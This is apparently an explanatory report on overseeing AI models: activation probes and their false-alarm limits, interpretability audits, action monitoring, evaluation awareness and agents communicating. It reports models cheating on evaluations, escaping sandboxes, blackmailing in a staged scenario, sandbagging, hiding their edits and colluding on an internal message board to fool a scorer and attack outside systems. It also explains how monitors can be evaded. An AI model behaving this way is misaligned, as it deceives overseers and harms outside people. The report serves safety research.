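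A probe will use any feature that separates the two groups of examples it is trained on, even one the developer didn't intend. The first examples from GPT-4o relied too heavily on particular words, so the researchers changed how they generated them. They also removed examples that a word-counting program could classify from words such as "minor" or "trivial". The finished probe still relied on some shortcuts. It gave a high-stakes score to a prompt about someone who had gone out through the emergency exit to collect a food delivery, and the score fell when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". Harmless-sounding language could also lower the score of a dangerous prompt.

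GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so a good result mainly shows that the probe agrees with GPT-4o. That may be acceptable for this concept, since people who checked a sample largely agreed with GPT-4o, in some cases more than they agreed with each other. Relying on GPT-4o's labels would be a more serious weakness in a probe for deception, because the labeller would have to know what the model took to be true.

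The developer also has to choose in advance which concept a probe should detect. A probe trained to detect high-stakes interactions won't necessarily react when a coding agent changes the expected figure in an invoice test. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that developers will have a blind spot for any concept they overlook, and leave open whether there are dangerous states that can be detected only from activations.

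### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose a company's model handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and its probe detects 95 percent of the harmful ones with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The probe correctly flags 95 exchanges, but it also flags about 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, and reviewers spending five minutes on each would need about 840 hours to check them all. For even half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01 percent with no drop in the detection rate.

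Researchers often summarise a probe's performance with AUROC, which doesn't show this problem. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen harmful example a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The high-stakes probes averaged more than 0.91 on the outside datasets, but at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the best probe caught only 43 percent of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55 percent for the best language-model monitor. In the company's million exchanges, that probe would raise 43 true alarms and the same 9,999 false ones.

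In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) used four benchmarks to look for a gap between a monitor's AUROC and the share of cases it catches when false alarms are kept low. On high-stakes inputs from McKenzie's project, a monitor that combined activations with text features had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64 percent of cases when Gao set the threshold to keep false alarms below 5 percent. On a benchmark for predicting whether a model would refuse a request, the AUROC was 0.935 and the detection rate was 72 percent.

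The result for agents was much worse. In AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents, a tool returns text containing planted instructions. Gao tested whether probes could predict from the agent's activations if it would follow those instructions. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 for individual attempts, but at the 5 percent setting it caught none of the 38 cases where the agent obeyed.

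Part of the explanation is that a monitor watching an agent has many chances to raise a false alarm. Each AgentDojo case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and an alarm on any harmless attempt counted against the budget for the whole case. If each attempt independently had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. With 20 attempts it would be about 64 percent. The threshold therefore has to be much higher than one that looks adequate for single attempts, and real misbehaviour may score too low to reach it.

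Thresholds also failed to carry over from one set of cases to another. The ones Gao had set for at most 10 percent false alarms on AgentDojo produced 18.7 to 20 percent in the test. Some benchmarks are too small for setting a threshold. To be 95 percent confident that the false-alarm rate is below 5 percent, a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless cases, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The fourth benchmark, with agents working in a web browser, had only 23, so Gao's procedure did not set a threshold. By the same formula, the company that wanted a rate of 0.01 percent would need about 30,000 cases.

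These experiments are small. The two on agents used one 7-billion-parameter model and one layer, and AgentDojo provided two fewer cases than the 40 Gao had required in advance. The experiments show that a high AUROC is weak evidence that an alarm will be usable, but they don't show that probes fail in general, and Gao doesn't claim otherwise.

Gao also argues that, in theory, a reader with unlimited ability who had the model's input text and weights would learn nothing more from its activations, because the model computes them from that text. Activations are useful because real monitors are limited. On the high-stakes benchmark, adding activations to a simple text classifier raised detection from 38 to 64 percent at the 5 percent setting. On AgentDojo, where the comparison included forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model that read the text, activations added nothing.

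### When the inputs change

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) describe preparing probes for commercial use. They trained the probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When choosing the threshold for flagging a prompt, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all traffic is harmless. They weighted a false alarm on a legitimate computer security question less heavily than a missed attack, because such questions closely resemble attacks and occasional mistakes on them are tolerable.

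They trained most of the probes on short prompts only. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and training on those raised the cost 22-fold. But probes that worked well on short prompts could fail almost completely on long ones:

| Method | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Weighted error across all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
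| Attention probe, learned weighting of tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads, highest-scoring tokens | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.1% |
| Selected probe, highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

A harmful request of a few dozen tokens hardly changes a probe's average score over a prompt of hundreds of thousands. Taking the maximum score avoids this but can cause false alarms, because in a prompt that long, some harmless token is almost bound to score high. The selected probe averages scores over short windows, using learned weights, and takes the highest result. A single odd token then matters less, while a short harmful passage can still raise an alarm.

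The selected probe performed nearly as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The researchers also tried using the probe for clear cases and sending the uncertain ones, about 8 percent, to Flash. This is similar to how OpenAI uses probes as a first screen. The combination had a lower weighted error than either alone, although the margins of error are wide. Google has since used the findings in publicly available versions of Gemini.

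Long inputs were easier to handle than multi-turn or disguised attacks. The probe missed 26 percent of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, while Flash missed 14 percent. Of the harmful requests that another model had disguised, the probe missed 42 percent and Flash missed 21 percent. Kramár and colleagues expect their techniques to give little protection against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

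More examples from actual use can narrow such gaps. In the high-stakes study, adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the probe's intended setting clearly improved it, and with more examples it outperformed the best language-model monitor. A company has plenty of user requests to use as examples. But both studies examined what was in the conversation, not whether the model intended to misbehave. Real examples of such intent are scarce, so developers usually have to stage them, and a probe trained on staged misconduct may not recognise real misconduct.

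### Methods that need no labels

Some white-box methods don't require the overseer to choose a concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and expresses each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. After training, a person or another model names each feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active. The features might include something nobody thought to look for, but training the autoencoder takes a lot of compute, and the names are interpretations that may be wrong or too broad.

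Activation oracles are activation verbalizers trained to answer questions about another language model's activations in ordinary language. A related design, the natural-language autoencoder, translates an activation into text and then tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone, which penalises descriptions that leave too much out. Such tools can express relationships that a list of features can't. They can also produce a fluent description that has no basis in the activation, and an overseer may have no easy way to tell.

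Anthropic researchers introduced a cheaper method in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. To build it, they calculated how a small change in the activation at one layer would change the final layer's vector at the same token and at all later ones. A Jacobian is the matrix that describes these effects. On any single prompt it partly reflects what the model is doing at that moment, so the researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts. They then read an activation h by computing

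softmax(W · norm(J h)),

where J is the averaged matrix for that layer, norm rescales the vector, W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final vector into a score for each token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The tokens at the top of the list form the readout. The model may never write any of them in the conversation at hand.

During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the model failed to find a bug in a codebase and turned to inventing one. The word "panic" appeared in a readout of its activations at the comma where its text made this switch, and "fake" appeared at the word "add", before the text contained anything related to deception. Another test used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the reward models used for training, and to hide that it did so. The words "reward" and "bias" ranked among the top 25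 words in the readout even on innocuous prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never did in a comparison model without that training.

An intervention provides firmer evidence than these examples, because a reader who sees "fake" in a list of 25 words can easily build a story around it. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was hiding an affair. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout, which suggested that the model recognised the situation as artificial. The researchers removed the directions for these words from the activations and ran the scenario again. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and attempted blackmail rose from none of 180 runs to 13.

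This experiment showed that the directions influenced what the model did. A probe alone could not have shown this, because it can detect information that a network contains but never uses. The experiment also showed that some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising that it was being tested, although the model still declined to blackmail anyone in 93 percent of the altered runs.

The lens can show only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also doesn't show how concepts relate. For example, "user", "lie" and "detect" could mean that the model is lying to the user or that it suspects the user of lying. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. The lens also covers only part of what a model does. Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked the representations the lens reads, Claude still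 conversed normally but lost its more demanding forms of reasoning. Misbehaviour that had become routine might therefore not appear in the readout.

### Giving the tools to an investigating agent

A tool can produce a relevant clue without leading an investigator to the right conclusion. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured whether investigators reached the right conclusion. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or inserting the expected answers into code so that it passes tests. They combined two ways of instilling each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models.

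The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It could chat with the target model and, in most of the 13 setups, had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and the researchers counted a run as a success if at least one guess described the hidden behaviour. They did 16 runs for each target model and setup.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. It did best, at 51.6 to 58 percent, with black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. In these setups, a second model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the responses to the agent at once. Without the second model, the same techniques were no better than chat.

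Whether white-box tools helped or hurt depended on how the researchers had trained the target. White-box tools had an average success rate of 46.9 percent, compared with 40.2 percent for chat, on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had gone through the weaker training against confession. On models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, the tools made almost no difference. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered success by three to four percentage points. One tool, which altered activations to make the target more honest, brought the overall rate down to 22.3 percent. The targets often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

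Tools that read a model's internals did help in some cases. With chat alone, the agent found one model's hidden bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. A feature dictionary raised that to 8 by pointing to features about AI governance, and activation oracles raised it to 14. But two of the black-box tools each reached 15.

The model that inserts expected answers into code is perhaps a more instructive case, because it resembles the invoice agent. The dictionary revealed a directly relevant feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding but never checked whether the model was writing answers to fit the tests. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. In other runs, the investigator hardly used a tool, or it relied on a poor one and stopped doing its own exploration.

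These results give reason not to judge a white-box method by its best demonstrations, but they don't settle how useful such methods are. A more capable investigator might make better use of the same clues. The target models may also be easier for white-box tools to read than ordinary models are, because narrow training of this kind can leave unusually clear traces in the activations. If the tools struggle under those conditions, a fault that emerged gradually over a long training run could be even harder to find.

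### Drift during training

Further training can change how a model represents a concept, which is known as representational drift, but a probe trained earlier keeps its old weights. If the direction for "cyberattack" turned by 60 degrees, the concept would contribute only half as much to w·h, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. The probe would begin to miss attacks, and its output would not show that anything was wrong.

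The July 2026 study compared a base model with the finished assistant built from it, using a prompt in which a user says that 8,000 mg of Tylenol has taken all the pain away. At the same token, the leading words for the base model were "pain", "now" and "feels", while those for the assistant were "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". In this case, training made the activations more useful to an overseer, but it also changed them so much that a tool fitted to the base model might have misread the assistant.

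This comparison is between two very different stages of development and doesn't show what a longer run of reinforcement learning would do to a finished model. One of the projects Taylor would most like researchers to take on is measuring whether concepts change during such training and whether white-box methods become harder to build afterwards.

If drift only moves a concept to a new direction, a developer who has kept the labelled examples can easily run them through the updated model and fit a new probe. The Jacobian lens is also easy to recalculate because it needs no labels. A feature dictionary takes much more work to replace. AuditBench used a dictionary built for the original Llama model on targets that had all been trained further, which may be one reason the dictionary helped so little.

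### Concepts without names and answers nobody knows

Refitting a probe doesn't help if people have no word for what it should detect. For example, a coding model might learn to track some combination of file sizes, naming habits and timing that predicts whether a change will pass its tests. If no programmer thinks in those terms, nobody will label examples of it. A dictionary might isolate the combination as a feature, but a person trying to name it would see texts with nothing obvious in common. An activation oracle would probably describe it with the nearest human concept, which could be misleading. The Jacobian lens can't name it unless it matches a token.

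Experts disagree about how common non-human concepts are or will become. Current tools can't resolve this, because a non-human concept looks much the same as a failure of the tool. The Anthropic researchers report that they can't make sense of some of their readouts. They don't know whether these are noise, concepts that need more than one token, or real content they fail to recognise.

Interpretations of a model's activations are hard to check because nobody has an independent record of what the model is representing. People can check a probe that detects harmful requests by reading the prompts themselves, but to check one that detects hidden intentions, researchers have to plant an intention, as in AuditBench, and hope that it resembles one that arises by itself. Interventions like the one in the blackmail scenario can confirm that a direction affects behaviour, but they don't reveal how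 many relevant directions the tool has missed.

### Training a model to satisfy its probe

A developer with a good probe for deception may want to use it in training by rewarding the model for low scores. The model may then stop deceiving, or its activations may just stop matching what the probe learned to recognise. Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning has the same flaw. In the second case, the developer can no longer rely on the probe to detect deception, and its low scores give them a false reason to trust the model.

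Training can change what white-box tools detect even when it doesn't involve a probe. Anthropic researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on its principles when someone interrupted a task to ask for them. In later tests, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more prominent in the readouts even though nobody asked for reflections. The model's behaviour improved too, with its average dishonesty score on one benchmark falling from 0.25 to 0.07. The score rose again to 0.22 when the researchers removed the new representations.

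Internal activations may not always reveal misbehaviour clearly. The same researchers examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and then gone through safety training. The training reduced the number of deception-related words in the readout but did not eliminate these warning signs. It also made the model behave well in chat-like conversations, but the model still misbehaved as a coding agent.

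UK AISI therefore recommends holding the most informative and fragile channels out of training. Taylor and his co-authors add that these channels should be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the ones developers train against. This condition is hard for probes to meet, because a second probe fitted to the same labels at the same layer would probably fail along with the first, even if nobody had used it in training.

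## What does monitoring actions catch, and what does it miss?

The software that carries out an agent's commands can log them whatever kind of network produced them. Unlike probes and chain-of-thought monitors, this record doesn't depend on how the model represents its concepts or what reasoning it writes down. A monitor could read the tool calls of a model that reasons entirely in its activations as easily as those of a model that writes out its reasoning.

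### What an action record contains

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer database to a new server. An overseer could later consult several kinds of evidence:

| Record | What the overseer might find | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | A command that exported 80,000 customer records | Whether the job required all of them |
| Code changes | Twelve new lines in the script that moves the data | How the script handles cases that nobody tested |
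| Outputs | A report that the move is complete | Whether the report is true |
| Permissions | An account that could also open the payment records | Whether the company meant to allow this |
| Network logs | Four gigabytes sent to an outside address at night | What the data was, if the connection was encrypted |

Different machines hold these records, so an agent with broad permissions might be able to alter a log on the computer where it works, but not one on a separate network device. An agent's permissions also show what it could have done. If its account could not open the payment records, investigators can look elsewhere.

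A company that rents a model from a developer can usually collect all of this evidence itself, without the model's weights or full reasoning, because the agent acts on the company's own systems.

### A floor for oversight

An action-only monitor sees what a model does but not its reasoning. Taylor's summary of the AISI report calls this kind of monitoring a floor for oversight, but not sufficient on its own. It is a floor because it would remain if the other channels failed. It works best when the action is plainly incriminating. For example, if a company has forbidden an agent to contact outside computers and the network log shows that it did, the overseer can stop the agent before investigating why.

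Cheating in tests is often of this kind. In July 2026, AISI published results from running five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks. It defined cheating as any shortcut that broke a stated rule or went beyond what the task allowed. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that all five models cheated. They looked up answers online, worked around network restrictions and attacked systems unrelated to the task. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that methods differed by developer, with GPT-5 models mostly attacking other systems and searching the internet, while Claude models bypassed sandbox restrictions.

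The models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning, and when AISI asked them afterwards, they named their wrongdoing and called it wrong less than half the time. The cheating was still visible in their actions. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service and used it to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

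Some cheating is harder to detect. A guessed answer looks the same as one the agent worked out, although a reviewer may notice that no work came before it. UK AISI used a language-model monitor alongside manual review, and tested the monitor against cases of cheating that people had found. It still treats its figures for cheating as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

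### The August 2026 incident report

AISI had a more serious case within days of those results. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a test of seven models on two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge such as finding protected data. AISI ran the challenge 122 times. It left internet access open so that agents could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

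On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. The evaluation team started reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, the team had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs using automated transcript scans and expert analysis, and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

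Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent, which invented online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. Agents also sent files to real people and planted instructions for other AI tools to pick up. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

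AISI could establish from the records what the agents had done and to whom. It could also see that when someone challenged the proposed code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. In a human employee, that would be strong evidence that they knew they were doing wrong, but it is harder to interpret in an agent that has been told to attack a simulated network, because concealment may have seemed part of the exercise. AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting on the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario.

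The instructions could also have confused the agents. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several that they were not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. But agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

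To learn more about motive, AISI had to run experiments and read the models' reasoning. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes how researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions, then either let it continue or asked it whether continuing would be harmful. The model would agree that the attack was harmful and then carry it out. When the researchers edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often.

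Mythos 5 also justified its attacks by wrongly concluding that the targets were simulated, and it never made the opposite mistake of concluding that simulated targets were real. AISI calls this motivated reasoning. The pattern is evidence against honest confusion, which should produce some errors in each direction. It does not prove that the model knew the targets were real, because its stated justification may have had little to do with why it acted.

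Overseers should respond differently to an agent that misunderstands its limits than to one that disregards them. In a later AISI test with simulated tools and no real targets, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target relies on, in 29.2 percent of runs. Financial Express reports that the behaviour fell substantially once researchers told the model that anything they had not listed was out of scope. Clearer instructions therefore seem worth writing, even though Astra had often recognised the scope in its reasoning before going beyond it.

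### Actions with more than one plausible purpose

Most actions are less clear-cut than submitting malicious code to a stranger's project. An agent that deletes a folder of old backups may be freeing disk space, as its user asked, or destroying the only copy of something important, and the command is the same in both cases. A reviewer can check the instructions, who owns the folder and which files the agent opened beforehand, but these may fit both explanations.

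OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents suggests how common this difficulty is. In *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, miclchen summarises five months of this monitoring, covering tens of millions of agent sessions. Destructive actions and unauthorised data transfers were rare. The more frequent categories, each still under 1 percent of traffic, included deception and concealing uncertainty. OpenAI's monitor could read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. An action-only monitor would probably have struggled to detect concealed uncertainty, because a finished file does not show how sure the agent was that it was right.

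An overseer can avoid some of these questions by judging consequences. A rule against deleting the last copy of a backup protects the data whatever the agent intends. But if the rule stops a deletion, the overseer still does not know whether the agent was careless or will look for another way to delete the data.

### Harm spread over acceptable steps

Suppose a program has 400 tests and an agent's job is to keep them running quickly. Each week it removes two slow tests and gives a sensible reason. After a year about 100 tests are gone, and if the slow ones were mainly those that checked payments, payments are now almost untested. A monitor that reviews one session at a time would see two reasonable deletions each time and never raise an alarm.

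*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) makes the general point that warning signs may appear only in aggregate or be spread across the parts of a system. An overseer can respond by keeping running totals or comparing today's code with last year's. This works for tests, which are easy to count, but the overseer has to know in advance which total will matter.

Oversight itself can weaken in the same way. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), the analysis from Oxford and SaferAI, used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to study how an AI developer oversees its coding agents. The method represents work as linked tasks to find problems that could arise even when each task stays within its normal range.

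The FRAM analysis found that safeguards could weaken together as managers grant exceptions to permissions, engineers remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and review requirements stay the same while agents submit more code. Each decision is reasonable, but all of them respond to the same pressures, such as productivity and alert fatigue, so controls meant to back each other up can all miss the same problem.

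Carlucci and colleagues describe a related cycle in the code. Agents read the existing codebase before adding to it, and the next agent reads what they added. Over months, the tests and documentation increasingly reflect the agents' judgement. If the agents share a blind spot, the tests that should have exposed it can have the same blind spot, and reviewers may come to see it as normal.

These findings come from public descriptions of how developers work, and the analysis does not establish that any developer's safeguards have drifted. FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately spread harm over many steps would be a different and possibly harder problem.

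### Work that the reviewer cannot judge

A complete record of an agent's actions is of limited use to a reviewer who cannot tell whether the actions were right. Suppose an agent rewrites 3,000 lines of the code a company uses to train its models. The reviewer can see every changed line, but checking whether the new version is correct might take as long as writing it. AISI warns that successful cheating is especially dangerous in fields such as AI safety research, where success is hard to verify.

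Reviewers under these conditions are likely to rely on the agent's explanation, a pattern Carlucci and colleagues call rationale-anchored review. More time might not help, because even a careful reviewer has already read the explanation.

A developer could test for this effect by planting known faults in code and giving the agent's explanation to only half of the reviewers. If that half found fewer faults, the developer could ask reviewers to record a first judgement before reading the explanation. This would reduce the anchoring but would not give reviewers the knowledge to assess the code. *Keeping an Eye on AI* notes that overseers may need new forms of expertise.

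### Harm completed before review

A monitor can identify misconduct correctly but too late to prevent it. Carlucci and colleagues analysed this with Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats an organisation as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. One of the unsafe commands they identified is a shutdown order that arrives after the agent has done harm. This can happen even if nothing malfunctions, because the warning may wait in a queue or the company may need several approvals before anyone can act on it.

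OpenAI's review of internal coding sessions arrived about 30 minutes later, by which time an agent making one tool call every ten seconds would have made another 180. People see only a small part of the activity, and at Anthropic they review roughly thirty summaries a week, according to Help Net Security. It may also be unclear who can intervene. Carlucci and colleagues found that the public record mentions authority to pause, restrict or reroute a model without naming who holds it, although developers may have settled this internally.

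In AISI's incident, staff responded quickly once alerted, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. General security monitoring detected the unusual traffic after the fact, and AISI had no monitor for watching the evaluation as it ran. AISI is now introducing one that can flag or block actions outside the scope of a test.

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues that people can intervene meaningfully only if they know enough about the system, can see what it is doing and have enough control to correct small deviations before they become serious. A detailed log that nobody reads until the next day meets only part of that standard, though it may still help an investigator.

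Checking every action in real time slows the agent down. If each check takes three seconds and an agent makes 600 tool calls, holding every call for its check adds half an hour to the job. Overseers can reduce the delay by holding only actions that are hard to undo. A programmer can restore an earlier version of an edited file in seconds, but cannot recall a payment or a message to a stranger so easily. The overseer has to decide beforehand which actions are reversible, but an edit to a shared file cannot in practice be undone once other systems have acted on it.

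### How reliable are automated monitors?

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors, 12 proprietary and 10 open-source. Each monitor received a task and another model's answer or record of work, sometimes with its reasoning, and had to decide whether that model had misbehaved.

The benchmark has 3,010 examples in matched pairs, one acceptable and one not, so that a monitor cannot succeed just by recognising a suspicious topic. There are three categories:

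- Safety and permission violations (1,172 examples) include harmful answers and insecure code.
- Sycophancy and bias (962) covers answers that a misleading cue has distorted. The researchers kept a case only if the model answered correctly without the cue and switched to the suggested wrong answer with it.
- Specification gaming (876) covers models that exploit a loophole to appear successful, much as the invoice agent did. Two experts had to agree on each of these.

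Performance varied substantially between monitors. Those with lower miss rates tended to have higher false-alarm rates, and open-source models missed more than proprietary ones. Yang and colleagues mostly chose models that cost less than $10 per million output tokens, so the results may understate what a developer could achieve with its strongest model. On the other hand, they left out cases where nobody could tell gaming from incompetence, which real monitors have to handle. Half of the examples are misbehaviour, a far higher share than in ordinary use.

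The researchers also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 153,581 examples. It got better at recognising misbehaviour similar to what it had seen, but did not reliably improve on unfamiliar kinds. A developer that trains its monitor on past incidents should therefore expect less improvement on new kinds. Carlucci and colleagues point to a similar risk when a company upgrades its agents, because the monitor's settings were chosen for the old model and the new one immediately behaves differently.

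A developer could try to measure such weaknesses before relying on a monitor, but AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that one monitor missed between 0.2 and 23 percent of successful attacks, depending on how testers generated the examples. NIST (2026) says validated methods for monitoring deployed AI are still at an early stage.

### When the agent knows it is being tested

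Developers also use records of a model's actions during audits to predict how it will behave in real use. They assume that the model behaves the same way in both situations. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, puts this assumption in doubt. If the model changes its behaviour because of this recognition, researchers call it evaluation gaming.

Suppose a model takes forbidden shortcuts in 10 percent of the tasks it classifies as real and in none that it classifies as tests. It correctly classifies 80 percent of tests and 90 percent of real tasks. An audit would find shortcuts in 2 percent of tests, because the model misclassifies only a fifth of them as real. In real use, the rate would be 9 percent. The audit log would record every action accurately, but the developer would still underestimate the rate of shortcuts by a factor of more than four.

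Real models do seem to notice the difference between tests and real work. The six that OpenAI examined in November 2026 wrote that they suspected a test far more often during tests than during real coding work. But a model may suspect a test and behave exactly as it otherwise would. To find out whether a model is gaming tests, researchers have to change what it believes about its situation and see whether its actions change. Anthropic did this by suppressing words such as "fictional" in Claude's activations, and attempted blackmail became more common.

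Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, warns that this problem could become harder to detect as models improve, because more capable models will probably be better at hiding that they have recognised a test. Financial Express reports that OpenAI has already found examples of sandbagging in its tests of GPT-6 Astra, as well as "oversight gaming", where a model considers how testers are judging or watching it and then acts in ways that can make their results less reliable. OpenAI added that this does not mean Astra routinely deceives users.

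A model can also behave worse because it believes a situation is artificial. Mythos 5 kept attacking real people while maintaining that they were simulated, and it might be more careful if it believed the setting was real. AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. A bad test result is therefore also an uncertain guide to real use, though few developers would want to release a model on the assumption that it will always distinguish a test from real use.

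Monitoring an agent's actions during real work can partly check whether it behaves differently in audits, because nobody has to stage the situation. A developer can run the same monitor on audits and real sessions and compare how often it raises a justified alarm. If the rate is much higher in real sessions, the audits may have been too easy to recognise as tests. The comparison requires similar tasks, because vaguer instructions from real users may lead an agent to break more rules even if it never notices which tasks are tests.

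## What can go unseen when AI agents communicate with each other?

When several agents work on the same job, an overseer could read every agent's log separately and still miss what they did together.

### How information passes between agents

Direct messages are the easiest exchanges to oversee. OpenAI trains its frontier models to start a small number of subagents, give each one part of a job and exchange information with them through an official collaboration tool. Since every message goes through the tool, the software can record its sender, recipient and text.

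Communication through shared files takes more work to follow. If one agent writes test results to a file and another reads them an hour later, the first agent's log shows a write and the second's shows a read, and the overseer has to match the two. With a memory store, where agents save notes for later sessions, weeks can pass between the write and the read. Agents can also inform each other without writing a message. An agent that moves finished invoices into a new folder shows the next agent which ones to skip, but the log records only that files moved.

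Agents sometimes find communication channels that nobody meant to provide. OpenAI reviewed its training runs and found that agents had left notes in shared infrastructure, often as a memory aid or to test how a system worked. Other agents found these notes, inferred that they were not alone and began using the same place to collaborate. On 12 May 2026, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking any other agent that found the file to upload it.

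### Two acceptable reports

Suppose a company surveys its staff and promises that no published figure will cover fewer than five people. One agent reports that the ten members of the design team rated their jobs 7.4 out of 10 on average. Another reports that the nine members who have been there for more than a year averaged 8.0. Both figures cover more than five people, as promised. But the ten ratings add up to 74 and the nine add up to 72, so anyone with both reports can work out that the newcomer gave a 2.

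The agents might have done this by accident or by agreement. If one had written in their shared notes that it would cover the whole team, and the other had replied that it would cover the long-serving staff, the exchange would look like a sensible division of work. Neither agent's record contains the newcomer's rating or a step that breaks the rule, so the overseer has to apply the rule to both reports together.

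With ten agents, there are 45 pairs of records to compare. With 1,200, there are 719,400 pairs and about 287 million groups of three. An overseer can't check every combination, so they need to know which agents exchanged information.

### The message board of July 2026

About 1,200 agents took part in the incident that ended in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software, and had launched tens of thousands of agents at once. Each should have been isolated from the others. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes what happened after some of the agents found they could leave messages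 in an internal service that supplied software packages.

Many of the agents could not complete their tasks as intended. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Late on 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, the total had passed 70,000 messages and files.

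The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not obtained properly. OpenAI was not using such a check, but hundreds of agents began working on ways to fool it, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. METR concludes that the attackers mainly wanted information about the scorer, while OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions to the tasks. The agents' messages and reasoning support METR's reading, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

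The agents on the board organised themselves. One agent sent about 10 percent of all assignments while it was active, and the recipients often passed work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced to it. Agents also set up rules for holding or vetoing an action, and after a case of mistaken identity, at least 19 posted keys for signing messages. These arrangements didn't always work. One agent gave others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead when nobody replied.

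Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their chances of passing, because the results would help the other agents. A reviewer who read only one agent's transcript might mistake this for incompetence.

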